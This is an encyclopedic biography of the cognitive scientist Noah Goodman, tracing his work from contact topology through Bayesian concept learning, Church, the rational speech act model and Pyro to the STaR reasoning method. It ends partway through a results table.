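# Noah Goodman's career in mathematics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence

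## Mathematics in Texas and the move to cognitive science at MIT (1997–2010)

Noah D. Goodman is an American cognitive scientist and computer scientist who studies how people reason, learn and use language, and how machines might do the same. Stanford University's *Noah Goodman* page lists him as Professor of Psychology and of Computer Science. He also co-founded humans&, an AI company that announced its founding in January 2026. He turned to the study of the mind only after finishing a doctorate in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shapes without regard to distance or angle.

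### Open books and contact structures

Goodman earned two bachelor's degrees, in mathematics and physics, from the University of Arizona in 1997. He completed a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Noah Daniel Goodman* entry lists his dissertation as "Contact Structures and Open Books" and his adviser as Robert Gompf, a topologist.

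Both halves of that title refer to ways of organizing a three-manifold, a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may close up on itself at large scale, as the Earth's surface does in two dimensions. The simplest closed example is the three-sphere, which is ordinary space with one point added at infinity.

An open book fills such a space with surfaces, called pages, that fan out from a common edge, called the binding. The binding consists of one or more closed loops, and there is one page for each angle around it. For example, the half-planes that share a vertical line as their edge form the simplest open book of the three-sphere once a point at infinity is added, which closes the line into a loop and each half-plane into a disc. In general, pages can have holes and handles. Someone who walks once around the binding crosses every page and returns to the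 starting page, perhaps at a different point. A map called the monodromy records this shift, and the page and monodromy together determine the whole space.

A contact structure assigns a plane to every point, tilted so that no surface, however small, is tangent to the planes at all its points. In the standard example, the planes lie flat along a vertical axis and tip steadily as one moves away from it. A contact structure is "overtwisted" if it contains a disc along whose edge the planes do not twist relative to the disc, and "tight" otherwise. Yakov Eliashberg proved that two overtwisted structures are equivalent whenever one field of planes can be deformed continuously into the other, which makes them easy to classify. Tight structures are harder to classify, so it matters which kind one has.

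An open book and a contact structure fit together when the planes can move arbitrarily close to the pages while still cutting across the binding. Each open book fits exactly one contact structure, up to deformation, but a contact structure fits many open books. Plumbing with a Hopf band turns one open book into another. A Hopf band is a strip with one full twist and its ends joined, so that its two edges link once. When plumbed onto a page, the band overlaps it in a square around a chosen arc that crosses the page from edge to edge. The enlarged surface is a page of a new open book in the same space. The band is positive or negative depending on the direction of its twist, and plumbing with a positive band leaves the contact structure unchanged.

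In *Overtwisted open books from sobering arcs*, Goodman (2005) gave a test from his dissertation for showing that a contact structure is overtwisted, using a page and its monodromy. The test takes an arc across the page and its image under the monodromy, and slides the image, with its ends fixed, until it crosses the original as few times as possible. It then adds three numbers: the interior crossings counted with signs, the same crossings counted without signs, and half the signed count at the two shared endpoints. If the total is zero or less, and the image cannot slide onto the original, the arc is "sobering" and the structure is overtwisted. The proof sweeps the arc once around the binding, which traces out a disc, and repairs the places where the disc's edge meets itself. If the structure were tight, an inequality for the resulting surface would require a total of at least 1.

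Some overtwisted open books have no sobering arc, but Goodman showed that adding and removing positive Hopf bands can always turn such a book into one that does. The method also settled a question from the topologist David Gay by showing that certain arrangements of surfaces cannot sit inside any closed symplectic four-manifold (a four-dimensional space with the kind of geometry used in classical mechanics). *Tight contact structures and genus one fibered knots*, by other topologists, uses the test to classify the tight structures that fit one simple family of open books.

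### The Giroux–Goodman theorem

In September 2000 Goodman, then a graduate student, attended a lecture at Stanford by the French geometer Emmanuel Giroux on the correspondence between contact structures and open books. Within a few weeks the two had independently found the same theorem, which they published together in *On the stable equivalence of open books in three-manifolds* (Giroux and Goodman, 2006).

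Every open book has an associated field of planes, which lie along the pages except near the binding. Giroux and Goodman proved that two open books in the same closed three-manifold can be turned into the same book by plumbing Hopf bands onto each exactly when their plane fields are "homologous". This coarse condition holds when the curve of points where the two fields share a plane but face opposite ways is a boundary, in the sense of homology.

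One direction is easy, because plumbing alters an open book only inside a ball and so cannot change the homology class. For the other direction, they first plumb negative bands onto one book until its plane field deforms into that of the other. If necessary, they add one more negative band to each, which makes both contact structures overtwisted. Eliashberg's classification then implies that the two structures are the same, and an earlier theorem of Giroux shows that two open books with the same contact structure become equal after enough positive plumbings. The argument bounds the number of negative bands needed, but not the number of positive ones.

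The theorem quickly implies a conjecture of John Harer about fibered links, the loops or sets of loops in the three-sphere that can serve as the binding of an open book. According to *A note on stabilization heights of fiber surfaces and the Hopf invariants* (2020), Harer proved in 1982 that one can build the page of any fibered link from a disc by plumbing Hopf bands, removing them ("deplumbing") and applying an operation called twisting. He asked whether twisting was necessary. Any two plane fields in the three-sphere are homologous, so the theorem's condition always holds there. The unknot, an unknotted loop, is fibered with a disc as its page, so it shares a common enlargement with any other fibered link. One can therefore plumb bands onto the disc to reach that enlargement and then remove bands to reach the other link's page, without twisting.

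Piergallini and Zuddas (2018), in *Special moves for open book decompositions of 3-manifolds*, used the theorem to handle plane fields that are not homologous, a case it does not cover. They showed that plumbing and one special local form of Harer's twisting are enough to relate any two open books of the same three-manifold.

The proof relies on deep results about contact structures, which do not appear in Harer's conjecture. Some topologists would still like a more elementary proof. Bode and Hsueh are looking for one, and in *Mutual arc presentations and braided open books* (2025) they prove a stronger, more symmetrical version of Harer's statement for an infinite class of fibered links. They also give an infinite family of links within that class that plumbing alone cannot produce, which shows that deplumbing is necessary.

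### The change of field

*Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* lists topology talks by Goodman at Stony Brook and Columbia in 2001, at Texas in 2002, and at the University of Pennsylvania and Bryn Mawr in early 2003. The next talk listed was at MIT's computational cognitive science seminar in December 2004, when he was a lecturer at St. Edward's University (2004–2005). In 2005 he became a postdoctoral associate at MIT with Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models human learning as statistical inference, and he was a research scientist there from 2008 to 2010. His paper with Giroux came out in March 2006 with an MIT address, more than five years after they found the theorem.

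In an interview with Uber (2019), Goodman said that mathematics was "way too esoteric for me" and that he became a psychologist after "a few false starts", but he did not say what those were. Neither the interview nor his curriculum vitae explains how a topologist came to speak at that seminar, what he spoke about, or why he chose the mind over some other less esoteric subject. Nothing in the published record connects his work on open books to his move into psychology.

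### Learning rules from examples

The central tool of Tenenbaum's group was Bayesian inference, a method for revising the probabilities of hypotheses in light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, its plausibility before any data are seen. The method multiplies this prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one across all the hypotheses. It requires a generative model, which describes how the data come about. Researchers can use such a model to simulate new data or to infer the causes of data they have already seen.

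Goodman's regular co-authors in this work included Thomas Griffiths at Berkeley and Charles Kemp at MIT. They shared the idea that people's hypotheses have the structure of a language. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum proposed in *Learning and using relational theories* that people hold everyday theories in a logical language, and that a theory seems complex in proportion to its length in that language. Two of the group's 2007 papers won prizes from the Cognitive Science Society.

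*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, applied the idea to an old dispute about concepts. Early psychologists treated a concept as a rule, such as "large and red and round". Later work undermined this view by showing that people find some members of a category better examples than others, which a strict definition does not explain. Many psychologists turned to theories based on similarity, which explain these differences well but do not explain how people combine simple concepts into complex ones. Goodman and colleagues kept the rules and attributed the differences to the learner's uncertainty about which rule is right.

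Their model has a small grammar that builds logical rules through a series of random choices. Long rules need more choices, so they have lower priors. A rule then pays a penalty for each example it misclassifies. For a rule $F$ that misclassifies $Q$ examples, the score is

$$P(F \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(F)\, e^{-bQ}$$

where $e^{-b}$ is the assumed probability that any given example is an outlier, which the learner should ignore. The penalty shrinks a rule's score without ever ruling the rule out.

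In an invented case with only two rules, the simple rule has a prior of 0.2 and misclassifies one example, while the complicated rule has a prior of 0.05 and fits every example. With $b = 2$, the penalty for one misfit is $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, so the simple rule scores 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027 and the complicated one 0.05. Rescaled to sum to one, these scores become about 35% and 65%. With $b = 1$, the simple rule gets about 60% and the complicated one 40%. Showing the learner the same examples twice has the same effect in the model as doubling $b$. An exception looks less like an accident when it is repeated, and the learner shifts from the simple rule to the one that accounts for it.

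The paper's example uses a classic set of nine objects, each with four yes-or-no features. A rule that uses a single feature classifies seven of the nine correctly. A rule with two alternative clauses classifies all nine correctly, but its prior probability is tens of thousands of times smaller. The model favors single-feature rules at $b = 1$, but at $b = 6$ the two-clause rule is the most probable. Even then it has only about 6% of the total probability, and the rest is spread over many other rules. The model classifies a new object by averaging the all-or-nothing predictions of every rule, weighted by each rule's probability, so its judgments are graded.

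Goodman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with people's judgments in several well-known experiments and in a further study with seven-feature objects, and found good agreement for both group averages and individuals. Some of the fit comes from tuning, because when they report a single result, it is the best from eight settings of $b$. Still, an earlier rule-based model that did about as well typically had several adjustable numbers, and it didn't explain why a learner should prefer the rules it found.

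A harder objection is that a model of this kind describes what an ideal learner would conclude, but not how a brain reaches that conclusion. The paper suggests that each person may hold only one or a few rules, drawn at random according to their probabilities, but average responses would look the same if each person weighed all the rules. The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a general version of this objection to Bayesian cognitive science in 2011, and Goodman joined Tenenbaum, Griffiths, Kemp and others in a published reply.

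### Church

Researchers usually had to write a new inference procedure for each generative model, such as a grammar for rules. Goodman's other main MIT project addressed this problem with probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that make random choices. Such a program defines a generative model because each run produces one possible set of data.

An invented example shows how to run such a program backwards. A program picks a coin, which is fair with probability 0.9 and two-headed with probability 0.1, and flips it three times. To infer which coin it picked when all three flips are heads, one can run the program 10,000 times and discard every run that does not produce three heads. About 1,125 runs with the fair coin and about 1,000 with the two-headed one remain, so the probability of the two-headed coin rises from 10% to about 47%. This method needs no formula derived for the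 particular problem, and it works for any program whose runs produce the observed data often enough. When they rarely do, more efficient sampling methods can replace it.

In *Church*, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008) turned this into a programming language. Church extends Lisp, one of the oldest languages in AI research, with random choices. It is named after the logician Alonzo Church, according to *Generative models*, a chapter of Goodman and Tenenbaum's online textbook. The main advance was that a Church program can call itself, create new variables as it runs and describe any random process that a computer can simulate, whereas the usual diagrams of probabilistic models list a fixed set of variables in advance. A single command, "query", computes what follows from given evidence, using general-purpose sampling methods that work for any program.

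Church also introduced the stochastic memoizer. Ordinary memoization stores a function's result and returns it whenever the function is called again with the same input. The stochastic version sometimes reuses an earlier result and sometimes draws a new one. A short program can use it to sort objects into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka, Daniel Roy, Kallista Bonawitz and Tenenbaum, all at MIT, wrote the paper on Church. They played on the language's name by giving themselves religious titles, with Goodman as "The Pope" and Mansinghka as "The Infidel". Goodman is listed first, but he did not create the language alone. *Natively Probabilistic Computation* (2009), Mansinghka's MIT doctoral thesis, also introduces Church as one of several new tools for computing with probabilities. Goodman returned to probabilistic programming years later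 at Uber, with a language called Pyro.

Tenenbaum, Kemp, Griffiths and Goodman set out the group's programme for a wide scientific audience in *How to grow a mind: Statistics, structure, and abstraction*, published in *Science* in 2011, after Goodman had left for Stanford. *How to grow a mind* argues that people, especially young children, learn so much from so little evidence by making Bayesian inferences over structured knowledge, such as grammars and causal theories. They learn the more abstract knowledge that guides those inferences, it argues, also by Bayesian inference.

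## The Computation and Cognition Lab at Stanford (from 2010)

Goodman joined Stanford in 2010 as an assistant professor of psychology, with courtesy appointments in computer science and linguistics. He became an associate professor in 2016, and in 2017 his post became a joint appointment in psychology and computer science. The psychology department now lists him as a full professor, but his public profiles do not give the date of his promotion. His page at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI still lists him as an associate professor, as does his curriculum vitae, even though the latter includes papers from 2025.

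Goodman runs the Computation and Cognition Lab at Stanford. He described its early aims in his summary of *Compositionality in probabilistic models of cognition*, a six-year, $600,000 grant from the James S. McDonnell Foundation. He called the idea behind his MIT work, that people reason by Bayesian inference over thoughts structured like a language, the "probabilistic language of thought". He proposed to judge the idea by whether it could predict experimental results and whether engineers could use it to build intelligent systems. The lab's best-known work applies the idea to conversation.

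### The rational speech act model

Listeners often understand more than a speaker's words literally mean. Someone who hears that "some of the students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if all of them had. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by treating talk as a kind of rational action. In his account, speakers try to be truthful, relevant, informative and clear, and listeners infer the speaker's purpose from the words. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), Goodman and Frank argue that these maxims were hard to formalize and could predict only the direction of an effect, not its size. The rational speech act model replaces the maxims with one quantity, the speaker's utility.

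The model has three steps. It begins with a literal listener, who rules out every state of the world in which the utterance would be false. For an utterance $u$ and a possible state $w$,

$$P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](w)\,P(w)$$

where $[\![u]\!](w)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false, and $P(w)$ is the state's prior probability. Next comes a speaker, who knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it:

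$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto e^{\alpha U(u;w)}, \qquad U(u;w) = \log P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strictly the speaker maximizes utility. At zero the speaker picks utterances at random, and at very high values the speaker almost always picks the best one. Finally, a pragmatic listener applies Bayesian inference to that speaker:

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

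Suppose that a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, using a single word. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so either word leaves the literal listener with a 50% chance of picking the right one. "Circle" and "green" each fit only one. With $\alpha = 1$, the speaker uses each word that fits in proportion to the literal listener's chance of success:

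| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in that column. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 1/2 to 1/3, which gives the blue square 60% and the blue circle 40%. The listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". Prior expectations can reverse this preference. If the listener thought the circle was twice as likely a topic as either square, the blue circle would be more likely, at 57%.

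In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) tested the model on sets of objects like these. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist, had already worked with Goodman on word learning at MIT. They recruited 745 people online and showed each person three objects that varied in two features, such as color and shape. Across the experiment, the target object overlapped with the others in seven different patterns (*Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*).

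Participants bet by dividing $100 among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the group did not know. These bets measured how much each object stood out and served as the prior. A third group heard a real word and bet on which object the speaker meant.

Average bets on words correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98, and average bets on objects at 0.99. The second figure is inflated by easy cases, in which a word fits only one object or does not fit an object at all. Without these cases, where the model predicted bets of 0 or 100, the correlation was 0.87. The prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

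Later experiments replicated the result and extended it to descriptions of spatial relations, where the fit was looser. Goodman and Frank report that people tended to perform at chance in games that required further rounds of "she thinks that I think", although one study found deeper reasoning in about 15% of participants.

The model may also explain why most five-year-olds accept that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them did, even though three-year-olds can solve simple games like the one with the blue square. Children can see all the alternatives in the game, but a child who hears the sentence about horses has to think of the word "all". On this view, children can make the inference but do not always know what else the speaker could have said.

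### Exaggeration

The basic model cannot explain why anyone would exaggerate. A literal listener who hears a false statement assigns the true state a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker would never make that statement. Justine Kao, a doctoral student in the lab, solved this problem with Jean Wu, Leon Bergen and Goodman in a 2014 paper on number words in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their model, a speaker may want to convey the price of something, a feeling about the price, or both. The listener must infer the speaker's goal along with the price and the feeling.

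An invented example shows how this works. A kettle costs $50 with probability 0.999 and $10,000 with probability 0.001. One buyer in ten is upset at paying $50, and every buyer is upset at paying $10,000. Half of all speakers want to convey the price, and half want to convey only whether they are upset. An upset speaker who paid $50 and wants to convey only the feeling does best to say "ten thousand dollars", because a literal listener would then be sure that the speaker is upset. With $\alpha = 1$, a pragmatic listener who hears "ten thousand dollars" concludes that the speaker is upset and assigns a 98% probability to the kettle having cost $50.

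Kao and her colleagues measured people's expectations about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops, and about how buyers would feel at each price. They used these as the model's priors, and its predictions closely matched people's interpretations. According to Discover magazine, 340 people took part, and they read a $10,000 kettle as an exaggeration and a $50 one as literal. They were also more likely to take a precise figure such as $1,001 at face value than a round one. In the model, this is because awkward numbers take more effort to say, so a speaker has little reason to use one unless the exact price matters. Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, that people and language models differ on this task.

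### The dispute over how researchers choose their models

By 2014 the 2012 experiment had become a test case in an argument about Bayesian psychology as a whole. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both then at New York University, had criticized the field in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013). They accused it of reporting mainly the tasks on which people look rational, and of choosing the details of each model after the fact to make it fit.

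Their example of a favorable task came from physics. Tenenbaum and two colleagues had found that people are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, and had modeled these judgments as Newtonian physics with some error in perception. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which obey the same laws. The model predicted that people would always answer correctly, but children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights on each side and ignoring their distance from the middle.

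Marcus and Davis argued that Frank and Goodman's result depended on an arbitrary rule for how speakers choose words. The model assumes that someone who means the blue circle says "circle" only two-thirds of the time. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the best option every time, so that person would always say "circle". In the example above, a listener who expected this would be certain that "blue" meant the blue square. Marcus and Davis calculated that a model with this rule fits the listeners' bets far worse. They stress in their *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* that the alternatives they tried were also probabilistic models with the same structure. They objected that the Bayesian approach allows too many models and offers no principle for choosing among them.

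Frank and Goodman had separate evidence for their rule, since the first group's bets on words matched it. Marcus and Davis replied that the question had produced that match. The instruction that people "should divide" their money between the words discouraged all-or-nothing answers. Marcus and Davis suspected that everyone would choose "circle" if simply asked which word they would use, but did not run that experiment.

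Goodman, Frank and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Griffiths, replied to Marcus and Davis in the same journal with *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Marcus and Davis responded in *Still searching for principles*. They accept one of the reply's main points, that work on the rational speech act model had used the same choice rule throughout, but maintain that Bayesian models of other abilities use several different rules. They also object that the model assumes, without justification, that a listener knows which words the speaker could choose from. As a further example, they cite an experiment on infants and a squeaky toy, for which they counted 43 plausible hypotheses and more than 7,500 equally well-motivated Bayesian models.

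The concession answers the narrowest charge, because researchers who keep one rule across many experiments are not choosing it to fit each one. The wider charge still has force, because each extension of the model gives a modeler more freedom by changing what the speaker wants, for example by adding the effort of speaking, a topic of conversation or a wish to be kind. Goodman and Frank also defend a more modest idea of rationality than the one their critics attacked. They write that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers, and that how rational speakers really are is a separate question. Real speakers, for example, often say more than they need to.

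### Inferring what people want from what they do

A listener in the rational speech act model infers a meaning by assuming that the speaker chose words sensibly. An observer can infer a person's preferences in the same way, by assuming that the person chose actions sensibly. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning, and it could let a machine learn what people value without anyone writing those values down. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) examined what happens when the assumption of sensible choice is wrong. They presented the paper at a conference in 2016, and part of their funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

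A person may smoke every day and wish to quit. Earlier methods usually treated departures from rational choice as random errors, so they would infer from daily smoking that the person values it. Such a method might correctly predict the next cigarette, so good predictions do not prove that a system has learned what someone wants.

Evans and colleagues included two kinds of error in the model. People in it can hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also be inconsistent over time, because they multiply the value of a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ is the strength of the discounting. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. On day 30, they switch to the $100.

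The expected utility of an action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\text{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the person expects to take there. People choose actions by the same rule as speakers in the rational speech act model, in proportion to $e^{\alpha \text{EU}}$. A "naive" person predicts $a'$ using the delay $d+1$, as if rewards will look the same later as they do now. A "sophisticated" person predicts it using a delay of zero, and so foresees giving in to temptation.

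The paper illustrates the difference with two people walking to lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. To infer preferences, the program considers many possible people, with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, and weighs each by how well it explains the observed path. From Alice's stop at the donut store, it infers that either her choices are very erratic or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than the donuts, since she would have walked on if she liked it much more. When a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her path has another possible explanation, which is that she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

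Evans and colleagues then asked whether people reason in the same way:

- In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two paths, having already seen evidence that the walker preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and to avoiding it for Beth's.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, and agreed with people on the top three for each path.
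- In the third, 50 people saw someone choose donuts on two trips and the cafe on one, reaching the cafe by Beth's longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

The third result is weaker than it looks. The reported margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split, and 50 yes-or-no answers would normally give a margin of about 14 points. An even split would still count against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the favorite. The model's 59% also depends on its priors, which is the kind of flexibility that Marcus and Davis complained about. The figure rises if one assumes in advance that people make fewer random errors.

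More seriously, the experiments test the program against other people's guesses about what someone values, which could be wrong. The paper names better standards of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for later work. The program can also correct only for the biases its designers specified.

### Web-books, collaborators and students

Goodman and his colleagues wrote the preference model in WebPPL, a JavaScript-based probabilistic programming language that he and Andreas Stuhlmüller developed. Their free online book *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* explains how to build such a language. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, his free online textbook with Tenenbaum, teaches the psychology through short programs that readers can run and change in their browsers.

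Frank has been Goodman's main collaborator on how people use language. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, led a project with Goodman on language understanding as social cognition from 2013 to 2016, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. The two also taught a course on meaning together. Goodman and the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, now also at Stanford, studied how people make judgments about causes. They propose that people decide whether one ball caused another to go through a gate by imagining what would have happened without the collision. In a 2017 eye-tracking study with three colleagues, they found that people's eyes followed the path the ball would have taken.

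Several of his doctoral students went on to work in AI. Stuhlmüller, who finished at MIT in 2015, led the research nonprofit Ought and then its spinoff company, Elicit. Long Ouyang joined OpenAI and was first author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, a method that led to ChatGPT. Michael Henry Tessler joined DeepMind, and Eric Zelikman later co-founded humans& with Goodman.

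Others stayed in universities. The list of former members in Goodman's curriculum vitae dates from about 2023, so some may have moved since. At that time Desmond Ong, who studies reasoning about emotions, was at the University of Texas at Austin, and Robert Hawkins, who studies how groups settle on shared words, was at the University of Wisconsin. Among the former postdoctoral researchers, Judith Degen was at Stanford and Gregory Scontras at the University of California, Irvine. Scontras, Tessler and the linguist Michael Franke later wrote a guide to the rational speech act model. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) calls the 2012 version "Vanilla RSA".

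### Honors

Goodman's curriculum vitae lists eight prizes for computational modeling from the Cognitive Science Society, with a winning paper for each. His biography on the website of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, lists seven. The table shows his main honors since he entered cognitive science. He shared the paper prizes with his co-authors.

| Year | Honor | Work or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Cognitive Science Society prize, higher-level cognition | Learning general patterns of cause and effect |
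| 2007 | Cognitive Science Society prize, perception and action | Learning causal models together with the concepts they use |
| 2010 | McDonnell Scholar Award | Research on the probabilistic language of thought |
| 2011 | Cognitive Science Society prize, language | How speakers reuse stored pieces of language and build new ones |
| 2011 | Best poster, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence | Using prior knowledge to search for good strategies |
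| 2012 | Cognitive Science Society prize, language | How a speaker's knowledge affects what listeners infer |
| 2013–14 | Roger N. Shepard Distinguished Visiting Scholar | Visiting post at the University of Arizona |
| 2013–15 | John Philip Coghlan Fellow | Fellowship in two successive academic years |
| 2014 | Cognitive Science Society prize, language | How listeners interpret sentence fragments and stress |
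| 2015 | Cognitive Science Society prize, applied cognition | Collective sensing in human groups |
| 2016 | Sloan Research Fellowship in Neuroscience | Support for early-career research, 2016–2019 |
| 2019 | Cognitive Science Society prize, language | How reasoning between speakers and listeners favors efficient languages |
| 2019 | Best student paper, AAAI (an AI conference) | Automated feedback on students' computer programs |
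| 2019 | Best paper, workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning | Machines that adapt their language to a partner |
| 2020 | Cognitive Science Society prize, language | How conventions spread from pairs of people to populations |
| 2020 | Best paper, Educational Data Mining conference | Faster statistical analysis of test answers |
| 2021 | Best paper, Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS | Passing on knowledge of complex tasks across generations |
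| 2021 | Best-of-year collection, *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* | Probabilistic programs that model emotion |

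## Uber AI, language models and Google DeepMind (2016–2025)

Goodman's first post in industry was at Geometric Intelligence, a startup that used ideas from cognitive science to build machine-learning systems that need less data. Its chief executive was Gary Marcus, who had criticized Frank and Goodman's language experiment three years earlier. Uber announced on December 5, 2016 that it had bought the startup. Marinova reported in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You’ve Never Heard Of* (2016) that the company was two years old and the price was undisclosed. Holden wrote in *Founding Uber AI Labs* (2016) that the startup's 15 members would form the core of a new research division in San Francisco. Marcus was to head the division, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Creates AI Lab, Buying Startup Geometric Intelligence* (2016).

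Goodman kept his Stanford professorship while working at Uber. His curriculum vitae does not list his industry posts, so it does not show when he joined the startup.

### Pyro

In his 2019 interview with Uber, Goodman said that the move gave his group the engineering support that a small startup had lacked. The group used this support to build Pyro, a probabilistic programming language. By 2017, almost all machine-learning researchers used Python, but most earlier probabilistic programming languages were not written in it. Pyro runs on Python and PyTorch, Facebook's free library for neural networks. Goodman and Fritz Obermeyer led the project, and seven others at Uber were on the development team. Uber released Pyro as free software in late 2017; Uber's own pages give both October and November as the release month.

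Church, Goodman's earlier language, inferred causes by sampling, which becomes slow when there are many data or many unknowns. Pyro mainly uses optimization. The user writes a model, which describes how hidden choices $z$ produce data $x$, and a second program called a guide, which proposes hidden choices that could explain the data. Pyro then adjusts the guide to raise the score

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\big]$$

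where $q(z)$ is the probability that the guide proposes $z$, and $p(x,z)$ is the probability that the model chooses $z$ and produces $x$. The score can never exceed $\log p(x)$, and it reaches that limit only when the guide's probabilities match those that Bayesian inference would give. In the earlier coin example, the guide is a single number, the probability that the coin is two-headed, and the score peaks at the same answer that sampling gave, about 47%.

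A guide can also contain a neural network that takes the data as input. Once trained, the network can infer the likely causes of new data directly. Goodman had already worked on this idea, called amortized inference, at Stanford with a 2013–2017 grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Neural networks can also be part of the model, where they learn steps that nobody knows how to write by hand. *Pyro* (Bingham et al., 2018) includes a short program that uses neural networks in both the guide and the model. The program learns to compress data into a few hidden numbers and to reconstruct the data from them.

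If no setting of the guide matches the correct probabilities, optimization gives only the closest approximation Pyro can find. In Uber's release announcement, Goodman acknowledged that a language able to express any model is difficult to scale. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages*, a 2018 study of several such languages, says that building Pyro on PyTorch and other software can complicate the code.

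Uber used Pyro to combine sensor data for its self-driving cars' maps, to make forecasts and to allocate advertising money. Siemens, IBM and several universities used it too, according to Uber's *Pyro Accepted by the LF Deep Learning Foundation as a Hosted Project* (2019). The foundation, part of a nonprofit called the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source software, took on Pyro in February 2019. Goodman said neutral ownership would make it easier for other companies to contribute.

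The lab closed the next year. *Uber's new plan* (Abril, 2020) reports that on May 18, 2020, during the pandemic, Uber announced 3,000 layoffs on top of 3,700 earlier that month. Uber's chief executive told staff that the company was winding down the AI lab, according to *Uber cuts 3,000 more jobs, shuts 45 offices in coronavirus crunch* (Fox Business). Goodman was still at Uber in February 2019, but his public profiles do not show when he left or whether he stayed until the lab closed.

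### The turn to language models

Language models, such as those behind chatbots, are neural networks trained to predict text. The publications Goodman lists for 2021 deal mostly with other subjects, including image recognition, education and how conventions form in conversation. By 2024, most of the lab's papers either studied language models or used them as tools. Many of these papers addressed questions the lab had studied before, such as how to interpret a metaphor, how much information to give in an answer, and how to infer someone's emotions.

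The lab also continued to use Bayesian methods. In June 2025, according to an unofficial copy of his X profile (noahdgoodman), Goodman introduced work that used them to predict when a model learns a general rule and when it memorizes. He wrote that much of the most interesting behavior of these models can be explained without knowing their architecture.

### STaR

The lab's best-known work on language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, but examples of written reasoning are expensive to collect. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Goodman had a model produce its own examples. Zelikman and Wu contributed equally.

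The method needs a language model, about ten worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. It then repeats a loop:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers' program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts but deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
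4. The program retrains the original model on everything it has kept, and the retrained model starts the next round.

The loop stops when scores no longer improve. Without the third step, which Zelikman and colleagues call "rationalization", the model would learn nothing from the questions it could not answer.

STaR resembles the lab's probabilistic programs. The reasoning is a hidden variable that leads to an answer. The second step discards the runs that do not produce the known answer, as in the coin example, and the third works backwards from the answer to reasoning that could have led to it.

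Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The table gives its scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions such as where you put grapes just before checking out. (The answer is a grocery cart.)

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, shown ten worked examples | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, trained on answers alone | 60.0% |
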